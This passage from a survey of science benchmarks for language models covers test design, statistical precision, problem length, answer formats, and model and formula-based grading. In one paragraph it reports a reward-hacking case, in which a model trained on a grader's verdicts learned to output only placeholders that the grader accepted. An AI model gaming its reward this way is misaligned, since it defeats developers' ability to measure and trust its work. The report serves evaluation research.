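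HLE-Diamond, which has replaced the original HLE in the Intelligence Index, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Critics of GPQA could not agree on which of the two it measured, and HLE-Diamond's even split allows a separate score for each. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark once per model, and a language model decides whether each answer matches the reference. The questions are public, so contamination will become a problem as the benchmark ages.

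Unlike a high score on GPQA, a high score on HLE shows that a model can answer specialist questions without a list to choose from, in subjects from ecology to Biblical Hebrew. A correct answer can still come from a shortcut. Phan and colleagues say that even a high score would not on its own suggest that a model can do research independently, because the questions are structured academic problems.

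### Physics problems that a solver can't look up: TPBench and CritPt

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, wrote or gathered 57 problems, mostly in cosmology and high-energy physics. The problems come from unpublished research, private course material and very recent papers rather than public collections. There are five levels:

| Level | Problems |
|---|---|
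| Easy undergraduate | 8 |
| Undergraduate | 13 |
| Easy graduate | 11 |
| Graduate or easy research | 14 |
| Research | 11 |

A research-level problem is about the size of one difficult step in a published paper. Chung and colleagues say that a model able to solve every such problem would be useful to theorists but still far from writing a paper, because much of the work is choosing a question worth answering and putting many such steps in order.

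TPBench requires a model to give its final answer as a short Python function. For example, the answer to the capacitor problem from PHYSICS, the set of PhD exam problems, is C = 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a). In TPBench's format, a model would write a function that takes ε₁, ε₂, a and b and returns C. The grading program runs this function and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares the results, so the model can arrange the formula in any way, and no language model has to judge whether two expressions are equivalent.

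A wrong formula is also unlikely to match the right one at every test point. This check is a big improvement on SciBench's, which accepts a single number within 5% of the correct answer. Chung and colleagues also avoided problems whose arithmetic would need a calculator, so the benchmark mostly tests physics and algebra.

When the project began in 2024, GPT-4o could solve almost no problems above undergraduate level. A few months later o1-preview solved many of the easy graduate problems, and in early 2025 o3-mini solved about half of the advanced graduate problems and a few at research level. The models often made algebraic mistakes that led to errors in later steps. Letting them check their algebra with Python barely helped. Calculation tools had helped GPT-3.5 more on SciBench, where the mistakes were mostly numerical.

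Those results are nearly two years old, and later models are far stronger at mathematics. The design is still useful because the levels share a format and a grader, so a reader can see the level at which a model starts to fail, which isn't possible with GPQA's single score. But the research level has only 11 problems, so each one is worth about 9 percentage points of the score at that level.

CritPt v2 covers only the top of this range. Its 70 unpublished physics problems resemble pieces of research, and answers can be numbers, formulas or Python functions. Artificial Analysis uses the 40 hardest problems for its index, runs each five times, and sends the answers to the benchmark's official grading server, so it doesn't need a copy of the answer key. CritPt is therefore better protected against leaks than GPQA, whose questions and answers anyone can download. A high score would be good evidence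 that a model can solve unfamiliar physics problems, although these problems are already formulated and have definite answers.

### From questions to research work

Even a hard, unpublished problem leaves out much of what scientists do. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from actual research projects. Panels of specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose projects that interested them and divided each into scenarios, the smaller tasks it requires. For a project to find a new way of making the malaria drug artemisinin, the scenarios include predicting the product of a reaction and working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, which records how its atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field.

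The panels then produced 1,125 questions for these scenarios, by hand or by filling templates from open datasets. They kept a question only if everyone agreed it was valid and correct. The benchmark, Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), uses the usual multiple-choice and exact-answer formats.

GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond. On SDE, the highest score by any model was 75% in materials science, 71% in biology and 60% in both chemistry and physics.

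Scores vary widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to make a molecule and 23% on working out structures from NMR spectra. A laboratory that chose the model for its GPQA chemistry score would not see this gap. Song and colleagues suggest using the results as a look-up table, so that scientists can check a model's score on their particular task before trusting it.

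Part of the gap comes from the lack of tools, not from research skill. Song and colleagues say that some scenarios are practically impossible for a human expert without tools, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal atom from the structure of the molecule around it, for which a chemist would run a program. A low score on such a question shows that a model can't do the job unaided, but it is hard to conclude more without a human baseline.

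Song and colleagues also conclude that extra reasoning has stopped helping much. GPT-5's score barely changed between medium and high reasoning effort in biology, materials and physics, but in chemistry it rose from 53% to 60%. If the questions are spread evenly over the four fields, chemistry has about 280, and a 7-point gap on that many questions could be due to chance. It could also be a real gain, so the evidence for a plateau is weaker in chemistry than in the other fields.

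Models from different companies tended to fail on the same problems. In chemistry and physics, the scenario scores of any two of the four leading models had a correlation above 0.8. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of the 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a kind of porous crystal. Song and colleagues attribute this to similar training data, and warn that taking a vote among models won't help much on such questions. Work on SuperGPQA suggests that the reference answer may also be wrong when every strong model gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, even if a panel approved the reference.

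In the second half of SDE, models work on research projects instead of answering questions. A model proposes a hypothesis, tests it with a simulation or experiment, and uses the result to improve its next proposal. The best model differed from project to project. Models also did well on some projects whose individual scenarios they had handled badly, which Song and colleagues attributed to guided exploration and luck. A model that can test many guesses doesn't need each one to be good. So a score on separate questions, even questions related to a project, is a limited guide to how well a model will do on the project itself.

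*HiSciBench* reports a similar drop within one benchmark. Its 8,735 items range from basic science questions, through reading papers and writing literature reviews, to analysing data and forming hypotheses. The best models scored 69% on the basic questions and 25% on the data analysis and hypothesis tasks. Success on the basic questions therefore did not carry over to the hardest tasks, but the two sets of tasks are too different for the 44-point gap to measure how much harder research is.

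Terminal-Bench-Science replaces exam questions with 70 tasks from five scientific domains, which the model completes by typing commands in a terminal. A task counts only if the result passes a set of automatic tests. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and gives the benchmark the largest share of its science score. Unlike GPQA, the benchmark requires a model to plan the work, use software, notice when something has gone wrong and finish the task.

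### Fewer problems, less precision

Realistic tasks take more effort to write and check than exam questions, and the newest benchmarks are small. The table uses the standard error formula for a model that scores 50%, with one answer per item. The last column shows how far apart two models' total scores would need to be for the difference to be more than chance.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error | Gap needed |
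|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SDE | 1,125 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| TPBench | 57 | 6.6 | 18.4 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 7.9 | 21.9 |

The science quarter of the Intelligence Index now consists of only 110 problems, 70 from Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 from CritPt v2. Given the weights of the two benchmarks, a model's combined science score has a standard error of up to about 5 points, larger than that of a GPQA Diamond score.

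## Problem length, solution steps and formula counts

Builders of science benchmarks often describe their problems as long, or as needing many steps, to show that they are hard. These descriptions mix up four quantities:

- the length of the question
- the length of the reference solution
- the length of the model's output
- the number of steps or formulas that a solution needs

A problem can rate low on one of these measures and high on another. SciBench's black-body problem is one sentence long and needs one formula, but its solution takes several lines of algebra and arithmetic.

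### Questions and reference solutions

Lu and colleagues give the average number of words per question for the school benchmarks. Other teams count tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one.

Word counts also follow different rules. Zhao and colleagues count words in the PhD exam problems in PHYSICS by splitting the text at every space, including spaces inside formulas. The capacitor formula C = 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a) therefore counts as seven words, but it would count as one if typed without spaces. It would be many tokens either way, so word counts for physics problems can't be reliably converted to token counts. The table below keeps each source's own unit.

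It includes three sets that are new here. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes another set called PHYSICS, with 8,284 problems from more than 100 textbooks. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,586 problems from the practice materials of 15 students who had won prizes in physics competitions. *Scientists' First Exam* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 830 questions, written with specialists, about research data such as the spectra of stars.

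| Level | Benchmark | Average question length |
|---|---|---|
| School | OpenBookQA | 10.6 words |
| School | ScienceQA | 12.1 words |
| School | ARC | 20.4 words |
| High school to graduate physics | PHYSICS (Zheng and colleagues) | 122.3 tokens |
| Graduate, 13 disciplines | SuperGPQA | 58.4 tokens |
| PhD qualifying exams | PHYSICS (Zhao and colleagues) | 82.9 words |
| Physics Olympiad | PhysElite | 135.9 words |
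| Research data | Scientists' First Exam | 88 tokens |

Xu and colleagues also give an average of 280 words in an appendix, but this is probably an error, because their main table lists 280 as the length of the longest answer.

The average question lengths for the two PHYSICS sets are in different units, 82.9 words and 122.3 tokens, so they don't show which set has the longer questions. Some comparisons between units are still possible, because a word contains at least one token. SuperGPQA's questions average 58.4 tokens, which is at most about 58 words, so they are shorter on average than the PhD exam problems.

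These averages omit much of what a solver has to read. In ScienceQA, 48% of the items come with a passage of text, which the 12.1-word average leaves out. SuperGPQA has almost ten options per question, averaging 12.6 tokens each, so together the options are about twice as long as the question. In Scientists' First Exam, each question comes with 2.3 images on average. When the task is to estimate a star's surface temperature from its spectrum, most of the information is in the image.

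Question length is also a poor guide to the kind of work a question requires. In *SuperGPQA*, law questions are nearly as long as science questions (66.4 tokens against 69.8), but 66.3% of the science questions need a calculation, compared with 0.5% of the law questions. Medical questions are much shorter, at 39.1 tokens, and 3.3% of them need a calculation.

The length of a reference solution is an even worse guide to difficulty. A typical ScienceQA lecture and explanation together have about 173 words, while the solution to a PhD exam problem in Zhao and colleagues' set has 231. The school solution is that long because its lecture teaches the rule from the beginning, whereas the capacitor solution uses Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the charge producing it, without explaining it. Length therefore depends heavily on how much the writer expects the reader to know.

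### How much models write

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, studied whether models' confidence indicates when they are likely to be wrong. They ran 12 open-weight models on 250 items from each of several benchmarks and recorded response lengths. On multiple-choice items they asked about each option separately, so a model wrote one response per option.

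| Benchmark | Ordinary models, tokens per response | Reasoning models, tokens per response | One response covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Easy Set | 368 | 851 | one option |
| ARC, Challenge Set | 387 | 880 | one option |
| MMLU | 500 | 1,310 | one option |
| SciBench | 1,029 | 4,086 | one problem |
| GPQA | 1,123 | 4,194 | one option |

Output length rises from school questions to graduate questions, more steeply for reasoning models. It barely differs between ARC's Easy and Challenge Sets, which fits the earlier suspicion that the Challenge Set was hard for the search programs of 2018 but not much harder in itself than the Easy Set.

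Each GPQA question took four responses, so the average over all 12 models is about 9,600 tokens per GPQA question and 2,300 per SciBench problem, although the two benchmarks look equal in the table. Müller and colleagues also list 2,229 items for SciBench instead of 869, so their version may contain different problems.

Output length can depend more on the model than on the benchmark. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, averaged 1,485 tokens per option on ARC's Easy Set, which contains questions for schoolchildren. Mistral-Nemo, a non-reasoning model, averaged 515 on GPQA, which contains questions for specialists. Comparing benchmarks by output length is fair only when the model and prompt stay the same.

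Zhou and colleagues limited every response to 1,024 tokens in their main test. Gemini 2.5 Pro often used all of them on reasoning before finishing its answer. It scored 8.0%, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.5%. Under a limit like this, a low score may only mean that a model reasons at length.

### Counting formulas

The formula count is the number of distinct physical or chemical relations a solution has to apply. In *Infinite Problem Generator*, Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar (2026) counted them automatically. They turned a list of mechanics formulas into a library of small Python functions, such as one that computes v = u + at, the speed of an object after steady acceleration. A language model then wrote new problems, each with a program that solves it by calling functions from the library. A problem's formula count is the number of different functions its program calls.

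Sharan and colleagues rate a set of problems as easy if they use fewer than 2 formulas on average, medium if they use between 2 and 3, and hard if they use more than 3. The model wrote 1,415 problems, and the team removed 80 that used one formula or none. By their own distribution, this raised the average from 2.90 to 3.05, enough to change the rating from medium to hard. The team had also told the model to choose three to five formulas per problem, so it isn't surprising that 57.5% of the problems used exactly three.

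The count also depends on what the library contains. The 38 problems with a count of zero were all about centres of mass. The calculation they require is mostly a weighted average, which the program can compute without calling a formula from the library.

Formula counts are easy to do by hand for the problems discussed in earlier sections:

| Problem | Benchmark | Formula count | Relations needed |
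|---|---|---|---|
| Push or pull on a cabinet door | ScienceQA | 0 | None |
| Ratio of blue to red light from a black body | SciBench | 1 | Planck's law, used twice |
| Binding energy of an exciton's third state | Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | Energy levels in a flat material, used twice |
| Halley's comet | SciBench | 2 | Kepler's third law; closest distance from orbit size and eccentricity |
| Pressure of nitrogen | SciBench | 2 | Moles from mass; van der Waals equation |
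| Spring-like potential | GPQA (example in a test prompt) | 2 | Energy levels; number of states at each level |
| Capacitor with two insulating materials | PHYSICS (Zhao and colleagues) | 5 or 6 | See below |

The capacitor problem has two formula counts because there are two ways to finish it. The reference solution uses six formulas: the matching of the fields where the two materials meet, Gauss's law, the relation between field and displacement, the voltage as an integral of the field, the definition of capacitance, and the rule that capacitances in parallel add up. A solver who divides the total charge by the voltage gets the same answer with five, because the rule for parallel capacitors isn't needed. A count taken from the reference solution applies only to that solution, and a model may find a shorter one.

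Steps are harder to count than formulas because there is no fixed rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Lu and colleagues explain the cabinet door example roughly as follows: a force is a push or a pull, with a direction; the baby's hand applies a force to the door; the force opens the door; its direction is towards the hand; so it is a pull.

That is five steps and no formulas. The Planck solution also takes about five: write the law for both wavelengths, divide and cancel the constants, work out the two exponents, combine the exponentials, and multiply by the wavelength factor. By this count, a question for young children is as long as a college problem. Another person could easily split the Planck solution into ten steps.

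### Whether the counts predict difficulty

Longer derivations should be harder because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent, it completes a two-step solution 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time and a ten-step solution 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the ten-step solution about 90% of the time. The number of steps should therefore affect weak models more than strong ones.

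Some evidence for this comes from Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*. Their benchmark has 500 physics problems, from high school to Olympiad level, and each asks for a formula as the answer. The problems require no specialist knowledge, but most need a long chain of reasoning. Qiu and colleagues recorded how much DeepSeek-R1 wrote on their problems and on four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Average output, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy |
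|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (school and competition mathematics) | 500 | 1,857 tokens | 97.3% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | about 8,000 | 5,372 | 58.7% |
| GPQA main set | 448 | 6,308 | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 7,741 | 79.8% |
| PHYBench | 500 | 10,636 | 25.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote least on the easiest benchmark and most on the hardest. Across the three in between, however, its accuracy rose with the length of its output, from OlympiadBench to GPQA to AIME. Part of this comes from the format and size of the tests. GPQA's 71.5% falls to 62% after correction for blind guessing, and the AIME score has a standard error of about 7 points because there are only 30 problems. Still, five benchmarks are too few to establish a trend when the three in the middle contradict it.

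Long outputs are also partly a result of difficulty, because a model that is stuck tries one approach after another. Output length is known only after the model has tried a problem, so it can't help in choosing hard problems in advance unless an earlier model has tried them.

Question length is no better at predicting difficulty when the model stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on SuperGPQA and 61.5% on the PhD exam problems, although the exam questions are considerably longer. The exam is also scored more strictly, with no credit for a partly correct problem, so long exam problems are difficult partly because they contain several questions. SuperGPQA covers many subjects besides physics, so this comparison shows only that length is a weak guide to difficulty, not that short questions are harder.

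Xu and colleagues tested a version of the same idea on PhysElite. They rated each problem from 1 to 7, using the source's own rating where there was one. Specialists rated the rest, guided by the length of the reference solution and the number of tokens a model had used. The students' scores fell steadily from easy to hard, but most of the 18 models did worst on the medium problems. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and two others scored more than 10 points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones.

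Xu and colleagues attribute this to training on Olympiad competition problems, which would help most with the hard problems, while the medium ones come from everyday practice material. If they are right, familiarity with a type of problem can matter more than the length of its solution.

Sharan and colleagues propose the length of a problem's solution program as a measure of difficulty, and report that it correlates strongly with the number of formulas (R² of about 0.95). This correlation does not show that either one measures difficulty. Each additional formula adds a function call to the program, so the two would rise together even if extra formulas made a problem no harder. Testing the claim would require comparing formula counts with how often people or models get the problems wrong.

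Gemini 3 audited the generated problems and judged over 99% of those with two or three formulas valid. In about 15% of those with four or more, it found that the solution didn't match the declared formulas and target. This suggests that the generating model made more errors when it had to combine more formulas. But the audit only covers writing problems, and solving them may be different.

Short problems can be hard. Davis and Aaronson's question about Sirius and the Sun, which GPT-4 failed, is only one sentence long because the solver has to find the data. SciBench's nitrogen problem is longer because it names the equation and gives the constants, which makes it easier.

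### What the counts leave out

Many hard questions have a formula count of zero. The hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam requires knowing an obscure fact, and the GPQA question whose answer is 16 requires specialist knowledge and careful counting.

Scientists' First Exam partly separates knowledge from multi-step comparison. On questions that require specialist knowledge to interpret data, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 30.3% and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 30.0%. On questions that require comparing several images, o3 scored 36.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 26.6%. Reasoning seems to have helped with the comparisons and not with the knowledge questions, which matches the large gains in physics and small gains in biology on GPQA. But there are only 125 comparison questions, so chance could explain the 10-point gap.

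A formula count also doesn't reflect the choice between laws. In SciBench's electron problem, the count is the same for Newton's formula and the relativistic one, though only the relativistic formula is right.

Finally, the solver has to work out what is happening in the problem before applying any formula. Xu and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that 31% misunderstood the physical situation, 25% misapplied a law and 8% misread the geometry or the figure. In one case, the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall and missed one of the two correct solutions. Only 37% of the errors were algebra mistakes, unfinished derivations or wrong arithmetic, which would be expected to become more common as formulas are added.

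## How answer format and test set-up move the score

The same model can get very different scores on the same science, depending on how an evaluator asks the questions and marks the answers. Some of these differences are larger than the gaps between rival models.

### What the listed options give away

One GPQA question describes two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly tell the two levels apart. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a ready-made version of the test, lists the options as 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts.

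A short-lived state has a range of energies about ħ/τ wide, rather than a single exact energy, where τ is the lifetime and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV-seconds. The two states here have widths of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁸ eV. Their levels are clearly separate only if the gap between them is much bigger than the larger width, and 10⁻⁴ eV is the only option big enough.

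Without the options, the item has no single answer, since a gap of 10⁻⁵ eV and a gap of 1 eV would both be right. The options also let a test-taker skip the physics. A bigger gap is always easier to see, so if only one option is right, it has to be the biggest.

In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had to deal with such items when they turned GPQA Diamond into a free-response test, GPQA-General. GPT-4o separated the questions with one right answer from those where any answer that meets a condition is right. For the energy item, the condition is a gap significantly greater than 10⁻⁷ eV. GPT-4o then checked that the option marked correct met the condition and rewrote the question without options.

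The table shows how far scores fell. The middle column applies the usual correction for blind guessing.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Share of answers known, corrected for guessing | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.1% | 49% | 30.9% |
| o1-mini | 60.0% | 47% | 25.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.3% | 40% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 33% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.7% | 16% | 5.6% |

Blind guessing accounts for 13 of the 34 points that o1-mini lost. Options also help because a model can rule some out, or notice that its own result matches none of them and try again. Part of the drop may come from faulty rewriting, since GPT-4o did the sorting, the checking and the rewriting.

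In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had two annotators search GPQA Diamond for questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer, and 126 passed. Without the options, accuracy on these questions fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best model scored 60%. The ranking also changed, with GPT-4.1 Nano moving up and Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropping sharply.

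Removing the answer options also increases the number of questions that no model gets right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a group of models the same GPQA Diamond questions with and without options, and used a panel of five model graders to mark the free responses. Without options, all the models failed the same 12.7% of questions, a larger share than with options. The free-response form therefore leaves more room for better models to improve on the score, although some of the questions that all models failed may have several defensible answers.

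Removing the options doesn't always make a question harder. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of real patient cases with expert grading, seven systems answered six cases in both multiple-choice and free-response form, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts. The verdicts differed in 16 pairs. In 10 of them the system passed only the free-response form, and in 6 only the multiple-choice form. Six of those 10 come from a single case about the neck, which all seven systems passed in free response but only one passed with options. A tempting wrong option can cause this, but six cases are too few to say how often it happens.

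### Answering without seeing the question

A model can sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Chance is about 10% on both.

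MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong options. Going from four options to ten should have made guessing much less successful, but the score for models shown only the options, without the question, rose slightly. The machine-written options must often look different from the right answer.

These scores don't show that models take such shortcuts in an ordinary test. Qwen3-4B had practised on each benchmark's options, and without that practice it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. Models may also not need the clues when they can see the question.

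Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options, without the questions, for 1,000 items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The models had no special training. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. The team then read 180 of the models' written explanations on ARC to see how they chose their answers.

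Some of the methods models used to answer from the options alone were shallow. One item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

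Models shown only the answer options often recalled facts about them, eliminated impossible ones or worked out what the missing question must have been. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time when it answered correctly and 9% when it didn't. Balepur and colleagues argue that reconstructing a question takes real knowledge, so a high options-only score isn't always a flaw. They can't rule out that the models had seen some of the items in training, which would produce the same pattern.

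The results on SuperGPQA are more worrying. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R answered without reasoning first, they scored about as well without the question as with it. Seeing the question made a bigger difference when the models reasoned first. A low SuperGPQA score from a model that answers immediately may therefore be a poor measure of its graduate-level knowledge.

Withholding the answer options until a model has finished reasoning removes much of the problem. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how models do without options only when the options were withheld in this way.

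### Option order and practice with the format

The position of the right answer can also affect the score. A model that always answers "C" scores the share of questions whose right answer is C. If an evaluator randomly shuffles the answer options in each of the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, that share will usually be between 19% and 31%.

*WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) avoids bias from answer position with GPQA-Aug, which contains each GPQA Diamond question four times, with the right answer once in each position. A model that always picks "C" therefore scores exactly 25% on its 792 items. The repetition doesn't make the test four times as informative, because there are still only 198 different questions.

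Small Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on GPQA-Aug, with 24.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 28.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. After training on multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from research papers, they scored 29.0% and 33.0%.

Such training partly teaches a model to give answers the grading script can read. On MMLU-Pro, the script could read an answer in 89% of responses after five training steps and in about 95% after 20. Accuracy kept rising after that, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning improved too. But anyone comparing a model before and after training should check how many of the early failures were unreadable answers.

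*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that reordering the options or changing how the script selects the model's answer could also move a model by up to eight places in the rankings on popular multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, had language models rewrite each of 11,842 items from six benchmarks, including GPQA and SuperGPQA, in four formats (multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open question). They then trained GLM4-9B, a small open model, either on multiple-choice questions only or on all four formats.

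| Format | Before training | After multiple-choice training | After training on all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 52.7% |
| True/false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 26.6% | 34.2% |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points and did almost nothing for the other formats. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice score would conclude that the model had learned some science. Training on all four formats used about twice as many examples as multiple-choice training, but a mixed-format set the same size as the multiple-choice set also led to better scores on the other three formats.

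Before training, the model solved 76.7% of the items in at least one format and 12.1% in all four. The first figure overstates the model's ability, because random guessing would get about half of the true/false versions right.

### How graders mark free-response answers

Even a multiple-choice test needs a script to find the chosen letter in each response. Chen's first script picked out the wrong letter in responses from models that write long answers. Its accuracy figure for Llama 4 Maverick was off by 26 points, and he had to regrade every stored response.

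Free-response answers are harder to grade, and there are three common methods.

- A numerical tolerance accepts any number close enough to the reference, such as SciBench's 5%.
- A symbolic check uses algebra software to decide whether two formulas are equivalent, so that 2m(g + a) matches 2mg + 2ma.
- A model grader reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether they match. It can handle answers in words.

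Chandak and colleagues tested model graders on a mathematics benchmark that can be marked reliably by rules. They measured agreement with the rule-based marks using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it had the reference answer. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it, because comparing two answers is much easier than working out whether one is right. Marks from a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached just 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve on their own.

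Graders do less well on varied science answers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,989 hard questions with responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and specialists labelled each response right or wrong. The best grader, a small model trained for the job, agreed with the specialists 91% of the time overall, with 96% in chemistry, 94% in physics, 90% in biology and 83% in mathematics. A general-purpose model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, reached only 69% in biology. Trained graders tended to reject right answers in an unusual form, while general models were more likely to accept wrong answers.

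These graders are small and already old. Liu, Zheng and colleagues instead used a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The vote matched human labels on 95.3% of a sample of 200 responses. The three human annotators all agreed on only 87.8%, so some of the disagreement between the vote and the human labels comes from answers that are hard for anyone to judge.

An error rate of 5% still affects the scores. If a model's true accuracy is p, and the grader accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the measured score is

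p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose a grader marks 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong answers as correct. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 86%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 14%. The grading errors pull scores towards 50% and shrink the gap between any two models by a tenth. A perfect model would score 95%, so the benchmark would be saturated at that score rather than at 100%.

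Model graders can also fail in ways no person would. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained a model with a grader's verdicts as the reward. The grader accepted responses that contained only a placeholder where the answer should be, and the model soon produced nothing else. The danger is smaller in a benchmark, which doesn't reward the model during the test, but a developer who trains against a similar grader could get a high score from a model that is no better at science.

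### Partial credit for formulas: PHYBench

Models answer each PHYBench physics problem with a single formula, which Qiu and colleagues grade in two ways. Accuracy gives a point for any formula equivalent to the reference answer. The Expression Edit Distance (EED) score also gives partial credit for a formula that is nearly right.

To compute the score, a program simplifies the reference formula and the model's formula and draws each as a tree, with operations at the branching points and symbols and numbers at the ends. It then counts the fewest node insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the reference tree into the model's tree. The relative distance r is this count divided by the number of nodes in the reference tree. An exact match scores 100. Otherwise the score is 60 − 100r, or zero if r is 0.6 or more. Large blocks of missing or extra terms lower the score by less than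 their size would suggest.

The answer to one PHYBench problem is the tension in a string, T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l. The right-hand side has a plus sign at the top. One multiplication below it joins 2, m and g, and the other joins 4, m, v₀² and l⁻¹. Each power takes three nodes (the power itself, the base and the exponent), which makes 14 nodes in total. Counting by hand, without the simplification step, gives these scores:

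| Model's answer | Changes | r | EED score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2mg + 4mv₀²/l | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2mg + 2mv₀²/l (wrong coefficient) | 1 | 0.07 | 53 |
| 2mg + 4mv₀/l (missing square) | 2 | 0.14 | 46 |
| 4mv₀²/l (no gravity term) | 5 | 0.36 | 24 |

The third answer adds a force to a quantity that isn't a force, so a physicist would reject it at a glance. It still scores almost as high as the answer with the wrong coefficient and nearly twice as high as the answer that leaves out gravity. The EED score measures how closely a formula resembles the reference, which is only loosely related to how good the physics is.

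The main advantage of EED scoring is precision. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems with EED scores separate models as well as about 1,500 problems marked right or wrong. The two scoring methods rank the models almost identically.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.9% on accuracy and 49.5 on EED, which gives partial credit. Physics students from Peking University, many of them gold medallists in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, scored 61.9% and 70.4. The gap is smaller with partial credit only because the model had more wrong answers that could earn it. The model averaged about 20 points per wrong answer, and the students 22. The students' feedback on clarity and ambiguity helped decide which 500 of 757 problems to keep, which may have raised their score a little.

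Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *CMPhysBench*, a set of 520 problems on the physics of solids and liquids, and found a weakness in the EED score when the answer is an equation. EED gave 100 to the right equation, to one with an extra term on the left, and to one with the whole left side replaced by zero. All three have the same right-hand side. PHYBench doesn't accept equations as answers, so this doesn't affect its results. The CMPhysBench version of the score moves every term to one side before comparing the trees, and gives the three answers 100, 52 and 0.

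### Prompts, tools and model providers

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduces four benchmarks, including MMLU and ScienceQA, and reports that prompt design moved scores by 5 to 9 points. The effect was positive for some types of task and negative for others, so no single prompt is best for all of them.

Access to software tools can nearly double a model's score. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 74% on its materials-science problems with tools and 38% without them. Both are fair measurements, but only the second measures the model alone. A leaderboard that lists one model's score with tools next to another's without them compares two different things.

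Prompts now matter less on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared four popular software versions of the test and found that no two use the same prompt and their default randomness settings range from 0 to 1. When it ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss under different prompts and settings, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on 198 questions.

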